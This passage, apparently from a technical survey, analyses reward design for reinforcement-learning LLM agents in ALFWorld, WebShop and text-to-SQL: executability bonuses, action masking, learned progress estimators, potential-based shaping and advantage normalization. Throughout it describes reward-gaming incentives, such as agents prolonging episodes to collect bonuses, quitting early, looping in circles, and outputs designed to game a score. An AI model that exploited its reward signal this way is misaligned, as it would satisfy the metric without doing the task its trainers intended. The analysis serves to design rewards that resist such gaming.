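With the bonus, the failed run scores higher than the successful one unless the task reward is more than 11β. An agent that finishes an ALFWorld task at step 8 of a possible 50 misses up to 42β in further bonuses. Discounting reduces the incentive to prolong the episode but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.95, 50 executable steps are worth 18.5β at the start of the episode, and eight are worth 6.7β.

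The successful run incurs a smaller penalty than the failed one, but quitting incurs no more penalty than success, so only the task reward separates quitting from success. An agent that has little chance of success and expects some of its actions to fail is better off quitting.

An agent can quit only if it has a way to end the episode. ALFWorld runs continue until the agent succeeds or reaches the step limit, so quitting is rarely a problem there. In WebShop, an agent can end the episode by buying any product.

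Points24, a card game that Wei and colleagues use, also lets the agent end the game early. The agent builds a formula from four cards, one number or symbol at a time, and tries to reach 24. An illegal move gets a reward of −1 and a legal one gets 0. Playing "=" ends the game, with a reward of 10 for a correct formula and −1 for a wrong one. An agent can therefore limit its loss to 1 by playing "=" immediately.

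GPT-4o solved 2.5% of the hands and had an average return of −6.35. Under these rules, that return implies between five and six illegal moves per hand. A small convolutional network solved none but had a much better average return of −1.12, which implies about one illegal move in every eight hands. The network's score comes from earlier work, and it is unclear from the score whether the network quit early or made legal moves that did not solve the hand.

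Both the bonus and the penalty also discourage informative attempts. Suppose an agent tries an action that works with probability p. Under the bonus, the attempt earns pβ on average, while a safe action such as "look" earns β. Under the penalty, the attempt earns −(1 − p)β on average, while "look" earns 0. The attempt earns (1 − p)β less than "look" in both cases, so replacing a penalty with a bonus doesn't make experimenting more attractive relative to a safe action, though it does make it more attractive than quitting.

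One way to soften this is not to penalize the first failure. Dupty and colleagues' penalty on repeated observations has this effect in ALFWorld, because the first failure message in an episode is not a repeat.

A trainer who prefers the bonus can keep it from favoring long episodes by also giving a successful agent β for every unused step. With a limit of 50 steps, the successful mug run would then receive 8β + 42β = 50β, while the failed run would still receive 19β and the quitter β. However, an agent that spent all 50 steps on executable but useless actions would also receive 50β, so the trainer would still need a task reward to distinguish it from the agent that delivered the mug.

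### Using the list of actions without a reward

If a program can list the executable actions, a developer may not need to turn that list into a reward. The developer can show it to the agent, restrict the agent's choice to it, or translate whatever the agent writes into one of its entries. (Checking a whole plan before execution is another option, with the mixed results described earlier.)

**Showing the list** is the simplest option and leaves the training algorithm unchanged, but the list takes up space in every prompt. Chen and colleagues cut ALFWorld prompts to 2,048 tokens by removing text from the beginning, where their template states the task, so a long enough list would push the task out of the prompt.

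The agent can also ignore the list. Dupty and colleagues included it in every prompt, but after 100 training steps without their penalty, 32% of the agent's actions in familiar rooms still violated a precondition. Two agents trained for longer violated preconditions in only 2.0% and 2.6% of their actions. A grounding reward would therefore have had many violations to correct early in training. By the end, g_t would have been 1 at almost every step, so it would have varied too little to teach the agent much.

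**Restricting the choice** guarantees that the agent selects an executable action. Wen, Wan and colleagues, in *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, describe how two earlier methods, GLAM and TWOSOME, do this with a language model. GLAM is the method of Carta and colleagues from the first section, in which a program samples one of the feasible commands according to the model's probabilities. In TWOSOME, the probability of command a in situation s is

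P(a | s) = exp(log π(a | s) / L(a)) / Σ exp(log π(a′ | s) / L(a′))

where π(a | s) is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens of the command, L(a) is the command's length in tokens or words, and the sum runs over all feasible commands.

Dividing by the length prevents short commands from being chosen just because they are short. Suppose a three-token command has a probability of 0.5 for each token, and a one-token command has a probability of 0.2. The products are 0.125 and 0.2, so without the correction the program would choose the longer command 38% of the time. With the correction, the values are 0.5 and 0.2, and the program would choose the longer command 71% of the time.

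However, the program has to score every feasible command at every step. Yan and colleagues put the maximum in ALFWorld at 50 commands. If the action is code, as in one of Wen and colleagues' test environments, nobody can list all the options, so the method can't be used.

Outside language models, researchers usually prevent invalid actions by masking, which sets their probability to zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared masking with a negative reward for invalid actions. Masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, but agents trained with the negative reward sometimes struggled to find even their first positive reward.

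*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its example, an agent must walk down a corridor to a staircase and then descend. "Descend" is invalid everywhere in the corridor, so each update there makes it less probable. The same network parameters control the agent's choice at the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less probable there before the agent has reached the staircase.

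They prove a bound on this effect. If the agent starts with n equally probable actions, then after T updates the probability of the valid action in the unvisited state is at most

e^(−K_T) / n

where K_T adds up how strongly each update has pushed the action down in that state. At K_T = 3, the action has no more than a twentieth of its original probability. The proof assumes that invalid actions are always worse than the best valid one, and that the network represents the unvisited state in a way that overlaps with the states it has visited. Encouraging the agent to keep its choices varied puts a floor under the probability, at some cost in learning speed.

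"Cool mug 1 with fridge 1", like "descend", fails nearly everywhere but is essential in one place. A grounding reward might therefore make an agent less likely to cool the mug even at the fridge. But Zabounidis and colleagues tested game-playing agents. A pretrained language model does not start with equal probabilities for all actions, and it already associates fridges with cooling.

The little evidence from ALFWorld is reassuring. Dupty and colleagues' agent, which was penalized for repeated failures, among other things, issued 17 "cool" commands over 128 episodes, the same number as a comparison agent without that penalty. All 17 were executable. The list in the prompt may have helped, and the penalty was small, so a trainer using a larger one would benefit from tracking rare commands separately.

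Agents trained with masking may come to depend on the masks. In the 2020 study, agents still behaved usefully after the masks were removed, but in the harder games that Zabounidis and colleagues used, the performance of ordinary masked agents collapsed without them. An agent that never considers an invalid action gets no training signal for recognizing one. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict which actions were valid. Replacing the true masks with these predictions at test time lowered the score only from 43.9 to 43.2. This approach suits a developer who can list the executable actions in a simulator but not in the real application.

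**Mapping text to an action** lets the model write freely, then converts its output into an executable command. Yan and colleagues search each output for executable commands and run the one that occurs most often. For example, "I will choose" followed by a command becomes just the command. If an output contains no executable command, such as "You just picked up the desklamp 1", the program picks one at random.

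The environment then always receives an executable action, but it may not match the model's decision. If an output mentioned "go to fridge 1" twice while rejecting it and "go to countertop 1" once as its decision, counting mentions would send the agent to the fridge. When training rewards the model's own text, a lucky random choice would also reinforce a sentence that had nothing to do with it. Yan and colleagues avoid this by training the model on the action that the program ran. Their method needs a list of actions to search for, and they leave free-form actions to future work.

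An agent can fail a task even when all its actions are executable. Yan and colleagues also tested two learners that chose only from ALFWorld's feasible actions, without a language model to propose candidates, and neither could solve the tasks. Under masking or mapping, the environment accepts every action it receives. If g_t is computed from that action, it is always 1, and the bonus totals βT, which depends only on the length of the episode. A trainer who uses either method should drop the bonus or compute g_t from the model's original text.

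## Measuring task progress

An agent that wanders between two counters gets the same g_t as one that takes the mug to the fridge, so training also needs a signal that depends on the task. This signal can come from the final outcome, a program that checks subgoals, or a model trained to estimate progress.

The final outcome is the simplest measure of task progress, but early in training it is often the same for every rollout. If an agent solves a task with probability p, all G rollouts in a GRPO group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on long computer tasks, calculates that at p = 0.05, 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of sixteen contain no success. A grounding reward would still distinguish the rollouts in those groups, but only by their executability. Training would then favor an agent that wanders between counters over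 one that fetched the mug, reached the fridge and had a single command rejected there.

A program that checks subgoals can distinguish these two failures. Wei and colleagues' reward, described in the previous section, includes a simple version that gives 1 for reaching a subgoal. However, someone has to define the subgoals and the program needs access to the state, whereas a learned estimator needs only rollouts and their final rewards.

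### How SPA-RL estimates progress

Wang and colleagues first fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on expert runs. This base agent then attempts every training task ten times, with some randomness in its choices so that the attempts differ. The 2,851 ALFWorld tasks they used yield 28,510 attempts, or rollouts. Each rollout has a final reward between 0 and 1, and nobody labels the individual steps.

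The progress estimator uses the same kind of language model, with a small neural network attached to its last hidden layer. At each step, the language model reads the task, the history and the agent's new thought and action. The small network turns the result into one number, ĉ_t. Adding these numbers over a rollout of N steps gives a predicted final reward:

R̂ = ĉ_1 + ĉ_2 + … + ĉ_N

Training minimizes the average of (R̂ − R)² over all the rollouts, where R is the reward the rollout actually received.

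A shorter task is to put a mug in the coffee machine without cooling it. The agent starts at the countertop where the mug is, takes the mug, checks its inventory, walks to the coffee machine and puts the mug in, so R = 1. If the estimator gives these four steps 0.3, 0, 0.2 and 0.3, the scores add up to 0.8 and the squared error is 0.04. If further training changes the scores to 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the error is zero.

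Wang and colleagues then use these scores as c_t when they train the agent with PPO. The agent gets a reward of 0.4 as soon as it picks up the mug, instead of waiting three more steps for a reward of 1.

### Many splits have the same sum

The scores 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 look sensible, but the loss does not favour them over many others.

| Action | Sensible split | Equal split | All at the end | All on the wrong step |
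|---|---|---|---|---|
| take mug 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| inventory | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| go to coffeemachine 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| put mug 1 in coffeemachine 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four columns have zero error. When the sum is wrong, the loss doesn't indicate which step to correct either, because its derivative with respect to each score is 2(R̂ − R), the same for every step in the rollout.

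Other rollouts narrow the choice. If the agent also checks its inventory in many failed rollouts, a score of 1 for "inventory" would make those totals too high unless other steps received negative scores. But more data does not rule out the third column. At the last step, the estimator's input contains the whole history, so it could give 0 to every earlier step and assign its prediction of the outcome to the final action. This would fit successes and failures equally well but recreate the delayed reward that the estimator was meant to replace.

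Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) analysed the same squared-error loss in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. They called the problem "ill-posed" because there are far fewer rollout rewards than steps. Some solutions fit the data well but give the agent little guidance. They address this by predicting the final reward from a random sample of K of the T steps, multiplying the sampled scores by T/K to make up for the missing ones.

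With K = 2 in the example, the estimator adds up two of the four scores and doubles the result. The equal split always predicts 1, so its error is zero. The split with everything at the end predicts 2 when the sample includes the last step and 0 when it doesn't, for an average squared error of 1. The sensible split has an average squared error of about 0.15. The method therefore penalizes scores that vary a lot within a rollout. This penalty worked well in the paper's experiments with simulated robots, where every movement contributes a little. In a household task, where only a few actions matter, it also pulls the scores away from the sensible split.

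Another approach is to define the right split of the reward across steps before trying to learn it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of redistributing a delayed reward over earlier steps. Its ideal reward for an action is the change the action makes to the expected return. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 0.5 after it takes the mug, still 0.5 after it checks its inventory, 0.8 at the coffee machine and 1 at the end. The rewards are then 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Runs that go wrong later receive negative rewards at the point where they go wrong. The expected future reward after any action is therefore zero, so the agent can judge the action by its immediate reward alone.

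*SPRM* (2026), which scores reasoning steps, starts instead from the Shapley value, a game theory rule that credits each participant according to its marginal contribution. In the mug example, the task fails if taking, walking or placing is missing but succeeds without the inventory check, so the Shapley value gives each of those three actions a third of the credit and the inventory check none. The two definitions give rewards of different sizes, but both give zero to the useless step.

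Rollout logs may not contain enough information to apply either definition. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that the text history, the action and the outcome are not always enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, a machine might have a hidden switch and two buttons, and an agent might always succeed by pressing the right button when the switch is on and the left button when it is off. The logs would be the same whether the only combination that fails is the left button with the switch on, which makes the right button better on average, or the right button with the switch off, which makes it worse.

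A trainer can settle the question by restoring the same hidden state, trying the other button and comparing the results. This is practical in a simulator that can save its state, but restoring an earlier state is slow or impossible in phone and desktop environments.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their estimator had learned something useful by replacing its scores with alternatives in ALFWorld. Random numbers between 0 and 1, and an equal split of the final reward, worked no better than PPO with the final reward alone. The learned scores worked better than both, and better than estimates from further rollouts, so the estimator had probably not settled on an uninformative split. However, their full reward included g_t, and they do not make clear whether the alternatives also included it, so the grounding reward may account for part of the difference.

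### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding progress can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point. In a lecture on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with an example in which each step gives a reward of −1, each step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. A step forwards and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that keeps repeating them eventually collects more reward than an agent that rides to the goal.

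Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the ordinary reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back loses the same amount, apart from discounting. If each position on the bicycle's route has a potential 3 higher than the one before, the step forwards still earns 2, but the step back now loses 4. The round trip loses 2 in total, the same as without the extra reward.

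The same cancellation happens over a whole rollout. The discounted extra rewards of a T-step rollout add up to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s_0). This is the same for every rollout from a given starting state, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

The guarantee holds only if the original reward remains in place and the potential depends on the state alone. When rewards are not discounted, every policy must also eventually reach the end of the episode, and the end state must have a potential of zero. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

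The potential can count subgoals. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, which makes five subgoals. The potential is

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is roughly how many steps the whole route takes. If t is 20, the potential is −10 after two flags and −6 after three, so collecting the third flag earns 4. The closer the potential is to the best return the agent could still get, the easier learning becomes.

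Potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the potential is misleading. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's progress scores as the potential. They confirm the guarantee in a three-state environment, using misleading potentials up to 20 times as large as the ordinary reward. The best policy's value fell from 0.90 to −5.05, but the same policy remained the best. Wrong scores can still slow learning, and Hounwanou and colleagues have not yet shown that language model scores speed it up.

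Their method also divides a task into subgoals, which causes a problem that the three-state test does not detect. When the agent completes a subgoal, their formula uses that subgoal in both terms, then switches to the new one for the next step. If the completed subgoal has a score of 1 and the new one starts at 0, the formula never subtracts the drop from 1 to 0, so the agent keeps a bonus for each subgoal. Using the new subgoal in the first term at the step where the agent completes the old one would restore the cancellation.

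### What SPA-RL's invariance argument covers

Wang and colleagues argue that their progress scores also leave the training objective unchanged. They write each score as a change in a potential that depends on the whole interaction history e_t:

c_t = Φ(e_t) − Φ(e_{t−1}), with Φ(e_0) = 0

From step t to the end of an n-step rollout, the scores add up to Φ(e_n) − Φ(e_{t−1}). The second term depends only on what happened before the agent chose its action at step t, so it is the same for every action and drops out of the expected policy update. This leaves Φ(e_n), the sum of all the scores in the rollout. If Φ(e_n) equals the final reward, the expected update is the same as with the final reward alone.

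Any set of scores can be written in this way by letting Φ(e_t) be the running total, so both the sensible split and the one that gives everything to "inventory" pass the test. The argument therefore depends only on the sum and doesn't guarantee that the right step gets the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved a similar result for reward redistribution in general. If every episode keeps its total, the optimal policies stay the same, however poor the split.

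Unlike in ordinary shaping, c_t replaces the final reward instead of being added to it, so an inaccurate estimator can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the original task is to cool the mug, and the estimator's scores add up to 0.8 for a run that cools and delivers it, but 0.9 for a run that delivers it warm. The agent would earn more by not cooling the mug. If the same scores were used only as a potential, with the environment's reward kept and the final potential set to zero, delivering the mug cold would still earn the most.

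Wang and colleagues conclude that the sum is accurate by assuming a large enough model, independent samples and a convex training problem. The samples are a particular concern because they come from the base agent, and the estimator is trained on them before reinforcement learning changes the agent's behavior. Ren and colleagues describe the more usual arrangement, in which the reward model keeps training on the agent's new rollouts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator needs tuning for each domain and might become less accurate over thousands of steps.

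The argument also leaves out discounting, although their PPO objective includes it. At a discount factor of 0.95, one unit of progress counts as 1 at the first step and about 0.86 at the fourth, so how the estimator splits the reward across steps affects the return. The argument covers only c_t, not the grounding term βg_t, whose total can differ between two rollouts with the same outcome.

### A programmed measure of progress

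Hu and colleagues avoid the estimator by building tasks whose correct intermediate states they already know. In one task, the agent receives six months of messy retail records and must turn them into a clean database. A program generates the correct records, then writes them to files and damages the files in known ways. The agent sees only the damaged files, but the scoring program can compare the agent's work with the correct records after every turn. Hu and colleagues built 1,170 such environments.

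Each task has a set of checkable nodes, such as having the right tables or the right relations between them. Node v has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. A node's score lies between 0 and 1, and its credit is the lowest score among the node itself and all its prerequisites. The potential is the weighted sum of the credits:

Φ(s) = Σ w_v × credit_v(s)

Suppose a small version has three nodes: tables (weight 0.5), totals (0.3) and a summary (0.2), each requiring the one before. The tables are 60% correct, the totals match the answer, and there is no summary yet. The totals get a credit of only 0.6 because they depend on faulty tables, so the potential is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the agent then overwrites its tables and leaves them 10% correct, the potential falls to 0.08. The agent loses credit for destroying earlier work, which a one-time reward for each subgoal would not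 ensure.

An untouched workspace has a potential of zero, and the potential reaches 1 exactly when a separate pass/fail program accepts the work. Hu and colleagues test each environment with 14 ways of gaming the score, including empty output, copied input, and correctly formatted files with almost no content. They accept the environment only if all 14 score zero. These tests cover only the tricks their designers thought of, but a learned estimator usually comes with no such tests.

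The reward for a whole rollout is

R = [task passed] + 0.25 × Φ(s_T)

where the bracket is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. The second term is the sum of the changes in potential, multiplied by 0.25. Hu and colleagues deliberately break the rule that the final potential must be zero. Following it would make the shaping terms add up to the same total in every rollout, so a group of failures would again have identical rewards. They checked 24 groups of eight rollouts on the retail task. All 192 rollouts failed, yet the potentials differed within every group.

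A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so no failed rollout outscores a successful one. However, a less successful agent can still earn a higher average reward. An agent that never passes but always finishes nearly all the work averages about 0.25, while one that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.125. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

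They also compared ways of using the potential to train a 9-billion-parameter model, and tested the resulting agents on 18 computing and mathematics tasks. Rewarding only the outcome left the average score at 0.25, the same as before training. Rewarding changes in potential raised it to 0.29, and so did giving the full potential as a reward at every step. But the agent given the full potential could collect reward repeatedly by staying in a good state, and more of its rollouts ran out of space before it submitted an answer. Within five attempts, it fully solved one of the tasks, while the agent rewarded for changes solved two. The difference is small, but it is what we would expect from the bicycle example.

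The effect of a progress reward also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so if every rollout fails, tiny differences in the progress reward become full-sized advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) rewarded agents for improvements in their predictions, a signal that did not closely track the task. GRPO training could collapse when the task rewards in a group barely varied, while PPO did not collapse with the same reward. Hu and colleagues consider their method safe here because its potential measures real task progress.

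### Learning progress from successful runs

Few environments provide a known measure of progress for every intermediate state, but successful runs can supply approximate labels. *T2SPO* (2026) labels each state in a successful run with the number of turns remaining, then trains a model to predict this distance for new states. *3SPO* (2026) rewards a fall in a state's difficulty score and adds a reward for reaching a state new to the current rollout. The novelty reward has the most weight in states the agent has rarely visited, and weight shifts to the difficulty score as visits accumulate.

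Labels based on the number of turns can be misleading if a run contains detours. *PROGRM* (2025), which trains agents to use a phone app, tries to separate the useful steps from the rest. It extracts the longest sequence of actions shared by successful runs of the same task, which it calls a recipe. If the recipe is to search, open an article, open its menu and bookmark it, each completed step raises the progress label by 0.25. Scrolling between steps doesn't change the label. A failed run that got as far as opening the article is labeled 0.5 instead of zero.

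A language model with a small added network learns to predict these labels, and the agent's reward is the change in predicted progress since the previous step. Unlike the SPA-RL estimator, this model has a target for every step, so it does not have to infer each step's share from the total. The targets depend on the assumptions that shared actions are the useful ones and that they contribute equally. If every successful run began with the same unnecessary tap, the recipe would include it.

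On 150 test tasks in the WikiHow app, the agent succeeded 56.0% of the time before reinforcement learning. Training with a model that judged only the outcome raised this to 58.7%. Using a progress model trained on labels from recipes raised it to 59.3%, a difference of one task, and using one trained on labels from milestones built into the environment raised it to 62.0%. The progress models had a clearer advantage in recognizing success. The outcome model accepted failed runs as successes in 22% of all cases, compared with 7% for the recipe version and 1% for the milestone version.

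## Combining the two signals

A trainer with both a grounding reward and a measure of progress has to decide how to combine them. The trainer can add them as rewards at each step, convert each to an advantage before adding them, or count one only when the other reaches a certain value. These methods produce different training updates from the same rollouts.

Three attempts at the mug task show the differences. In the first, the agent picks up the mug and tries to cool it from the countertop at step 4, but the command is rejected, and the agent then finishes the task normally. In the second, it walks between counters for 50 steps. In the third, described in the first section, it keeps repeating a failing command.

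| Rollout | Steps | Executable steps | Executability rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Wandering | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeated failures | 50 | 19 | 0.38 | 0 |

Training should favor the quick success over both failures. It should also make rejected commands less likely, though it is harder to discourage the one in the successful rollout.

### A weighted sum at each step

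Wang and colleagues replace the final reward in PPO with a mixed reward at every step, r_t = αc_t + βg_t. When the environment rejects the cooling command, the agent does not receive β at that step, so the lost reward is tied directly to that command.

However, a bonus at every step favors long rollouts. If the learned progress scores add up exactly to the outcome and rewards are not discounted, the quick success earns α + 8β, the wandering rollout 50β and the repeated failures 19β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the totals are 1.8, 5.0 and 1.9, so both failures earn more than the success. With β = 0.01, they are 1.08, 0.50 and 0.19. The success earns the most only if α is more than 42 times β, and a higher step limit would raise that threshold.

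A trainer can avoid the dependence on length by adding β times the executability rate to the final reward, instead of adding β at every step. With β = 0.1, the three rollouts then earn 1.089, 0.1 and 0.038, and the successful rollout earns more than the wandering one as long as β is less than nine times α. But the whole rollout now gets a single number, so the signal no longer identifies the rejected command.

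Length matters less when only one final action counts. This is the usual situation in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. *SQLConductor* (2026) trains a model to direct the stages of that process, with the reward

r = λr_out + (1 − λ)r_exe

where r_exe reflects whether the final query executes and r_out how well its result matches the correct one. Some sums have more terms. *Reward Blindness* (2026) describes one that combines the correctness of the result with the choice of tables and columns, overlap with the reference query, valid syntax and a language model's judgment. Each term needs its own weight.

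### Adding advantages instead of rewards

When a rollout has several rewards, trainers normally add them up before GRPO compares the total with those of the rest of the group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one rollout earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. A rollout that only kept its actions executable would therefore be reinforced as strongly as one that also finished the task.

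GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. For an outcome reward and one other reward, the general form is

A = A_out + λA_proc

Applied to the mug rollouts, with the executability rate as the second reward, it gives these advantages (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts):

| Rollout | A_out | A_proc | A with λ = 0.5 | A with λ = 1 |
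|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | 1.15 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 1.56 |
| Wandering | −0.58 | 0.74 | −0.21 | 0.16 |
| Repeated failures | −0.58 | −1.14 | −1.15 | −1.72 |

At λ = 0.5, the order is right and both failures become less likely. At λ = 1, the wandering rollout has a positive advantage, so training reinforces it even though it achieved nothing. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that normalizing rewards separately still weights them implicitly and that conflicting signals still interfere with each other.

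Separate normalization has a clearer benefit when every rollout fails. Suppose the first agent had stopped just before the end, with the same executability rate but an outcome of 0. A_out would be zero for all three rollouts, so their combined advantages would be λ times 0.40, 0.74 and −1.14. If the trainer had added the rewards before normalizing, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have cancelled λ, as it does with small progress rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* proves this for its prediction reward and shows that a penalty on invalid actions behaves the same way when it accounts for most of the variation. The amplified penalty did not seem dangerous on its own, since none of the baseline runs with it collapsed.

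GDPO rescales the combined advantages across the whole training batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. If every group in the batch failed, this second division would cancel λ again. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a video-editing agent with the same general formula but left out the batch rescaling.

They also normalize the second reward turn by turn, comparing each turn with the same turn in the other rollouts. Their reward comes from a language model that judges each action, but g_t could replace it. At step 4 of the mug rollouts, g_t is 0 for the quick success and 1 for the other two, so the rejected command has A_proc = −1.15. With λ = 0.5, its total advantage is 1.15 − 0.58 = 0.58. Training would make the rejected command more likely because it belongs to a rollout that later succeeded. The total reaches zero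 only at λ = 1. Comparing by turn number also means comparing different situations, since by step 4 one agent is holding the mug and another has not found it.

Dividing summed rewards by their standard deviation can also go wrong when two rewards tend to move in opposite directions. The totals are then nearly equal, so their standard deviation is close to zero and the division turns noise into large advantages. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts GDPO partly for this reason and partly because a reward with a large scale dominates the shared standard deviation.

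The gains from separate normalization are modest. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required output format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains over GRPO were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct formatting.

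They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and the model never learned the format. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, the same change fixed the training failure and returned the agent to its baseline level. Removing the division is therefore not a reliable substitute for normalizing the rewards separately.

One of their experiments in effect uses a grounding reward for code. The model writes programs and is rewarded for the share of tests they pass and for correct answers of limited length. A third reward is 1 if the program runs without errors, even if it passes no tests. Under GDPO, adding this reward reduced the share of programs with errors on all four test sets, including from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests, but the test pass rate fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points on all four. Under GRPO, the same reward also reduced errors on every set, but the pass rate rose on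 three of the four. With all three rewards, the two methods had about the same test pass rate, and fewer of GDPO's programs had errors.

*TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the signals further. Its agent explores an unfamiliar database, commits to a list of the tables and columns it needs, and then writes a query. The quality of the list determines one advantage, which applies only to the steps up to that commitment. The result of the query determines another, which applies to the whole rollout. This agent answered 64.5% of questions correctly on BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. Training on the query reward alone gave 60.9%, and adding the list reward to the final reward gave 58.7%.

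Applying a relevant signal in the wrong place thus gave worse results than leaving it out. The comparison changed both the normalization and the steps that received the credit, so it is unclear which change mattered. The equivalent for executability would be to apply the grounding advantage only to the action that the environment accepted or rejected.

### Execution plus the change in a state score

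Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, deal directly with bad actions in good rollouts. They trained a small model that reads both images and text to direct a simulated robot arm. It has four actions: "pick", "place", "home", which moves the arm out of the camera's view, and "done". For "pick" and "place", the action reward is

r_act = r_exec + q(s′) − q(s), with q(s) = progress(s) − penalty(s)

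Here s and s′ are the states before and after the action. The execution term r_exec is positive if the environment can carry out the call and negative if the call is malformed, has no usable target or violates a precondition, for example by trying to pick up an object when the gripper is full. A program with access to the simulator computes q, so this method does not need a learned progress score.

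In one task, the robot has to put a Rubik's cube in a wooden box and a knife in a steamer. Progress is 1 for each object in its proper place, plus 0.5 while the arm holds either of them. The penalty is 1 for each object in the wrong container and 0.5 for holding something irrelevant.

| Action | q before | q after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cube | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Place the cube in the box | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
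| Place the cube in the steamer | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Pick up a candlestick | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All four actions are executable and would get the same grounding reward, but the change in q separates the useful ones from the mistakes. Picking up the cube and putting it back on the table changes q by +0.5 and then −0.5, so the progress rewards cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The agent still collects the execution reward r_exec twice, so the reward alone leaves some incentive to stall.

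The full reward for a turn is

r = 0.25r_grd + 0.5r_act + 0.25r_out

The paper's "grounding reward", r_grd, measures how accurately the model locates objects in the image, not whether an action is executable. The outcome term r_out combines final progress, speed and correct termination, and has the same value at every turn of a rollout. A successful rollout therefore raises the reward of all its turns, including any with a rejected action.

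Before training on these rewards, Wang, Fan and colleagues normalize them by action type. They compare a "pick" only with other "pick" turns from the same group of rollouts, and a "home" or "done" with turns of the same type across the batch. Some actions hardly ever fail, so if a trainer compared "look" with "cool" in ALFWorld, "look" would gain an advantage just from being safe. But the agent cannot learn from comparisons among "look" actions that it should have done something else.

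They then adjust the advantage A of each "pick" and "place" turn:

| Turn | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|
| Invalid action | min(A, −0.02) |
| Executable, but q does not rise | min(A, −0.01) |
| Executable, and q rises | max(A, 0.02) |

The rules in the first two rows cap the advantage, and the rule in the third sets a minimum. The rejected cooling command had an advantage of 0.58 under the turn-by-turn sum. The first rule would replace that with −0.02, so success later in the rollout could no longer reinforce the command.

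Suppose q counts how many of three steps the agent has completed: holding the mug, cooling it and delivering it. In the wandering rollout, every walk between counters would get a reward of at most −0.01. In the run with repeated failures, the 31 rejected commands would get at most −0.02, while picking up the mug would get at least 0.02 even though the rollout failed.

The limits are small compared with ordinary advantages, which are often around 1, and an action that already had an advantage of −1.2 keeps it. The limits mainly stop training from pushing an action in the wrong direction. They also provide a weak signal when normalization gives none. For example, if every "pick" in a group fails and earns the same reward, all their advantages are zero, and the first rule lowers them to −0.02.

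In ALFWorld, the second rule would discourage walking to the fridge with the mug, because that step leaves this q unchanged even though the task requires it. It would also discourage opening a drawer that turns out to be empty. The robot tasks mostly avoid this problem because a "pick" or "place" includes the arm's movement and the rules do not apply to "home". A trainer in ALFWorld could use a finer state score, or adopt only the rule for invalid actions, which requires only g_t.

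### Paying only after success, or only after failure

A gate makes one reward conditional on another. Usually, the agent gets the additional reward only if it succeeds. *DualSQL* (2026) gives 1 for a correct query, another 0.1 if the agent also used its tools, and 0 for a wrong query regardless of tool use. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, multiplies the score for the reasoning steps by the correctness of the answer, which is 0 or 1, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for its format, and a correct one up to about 1.21.

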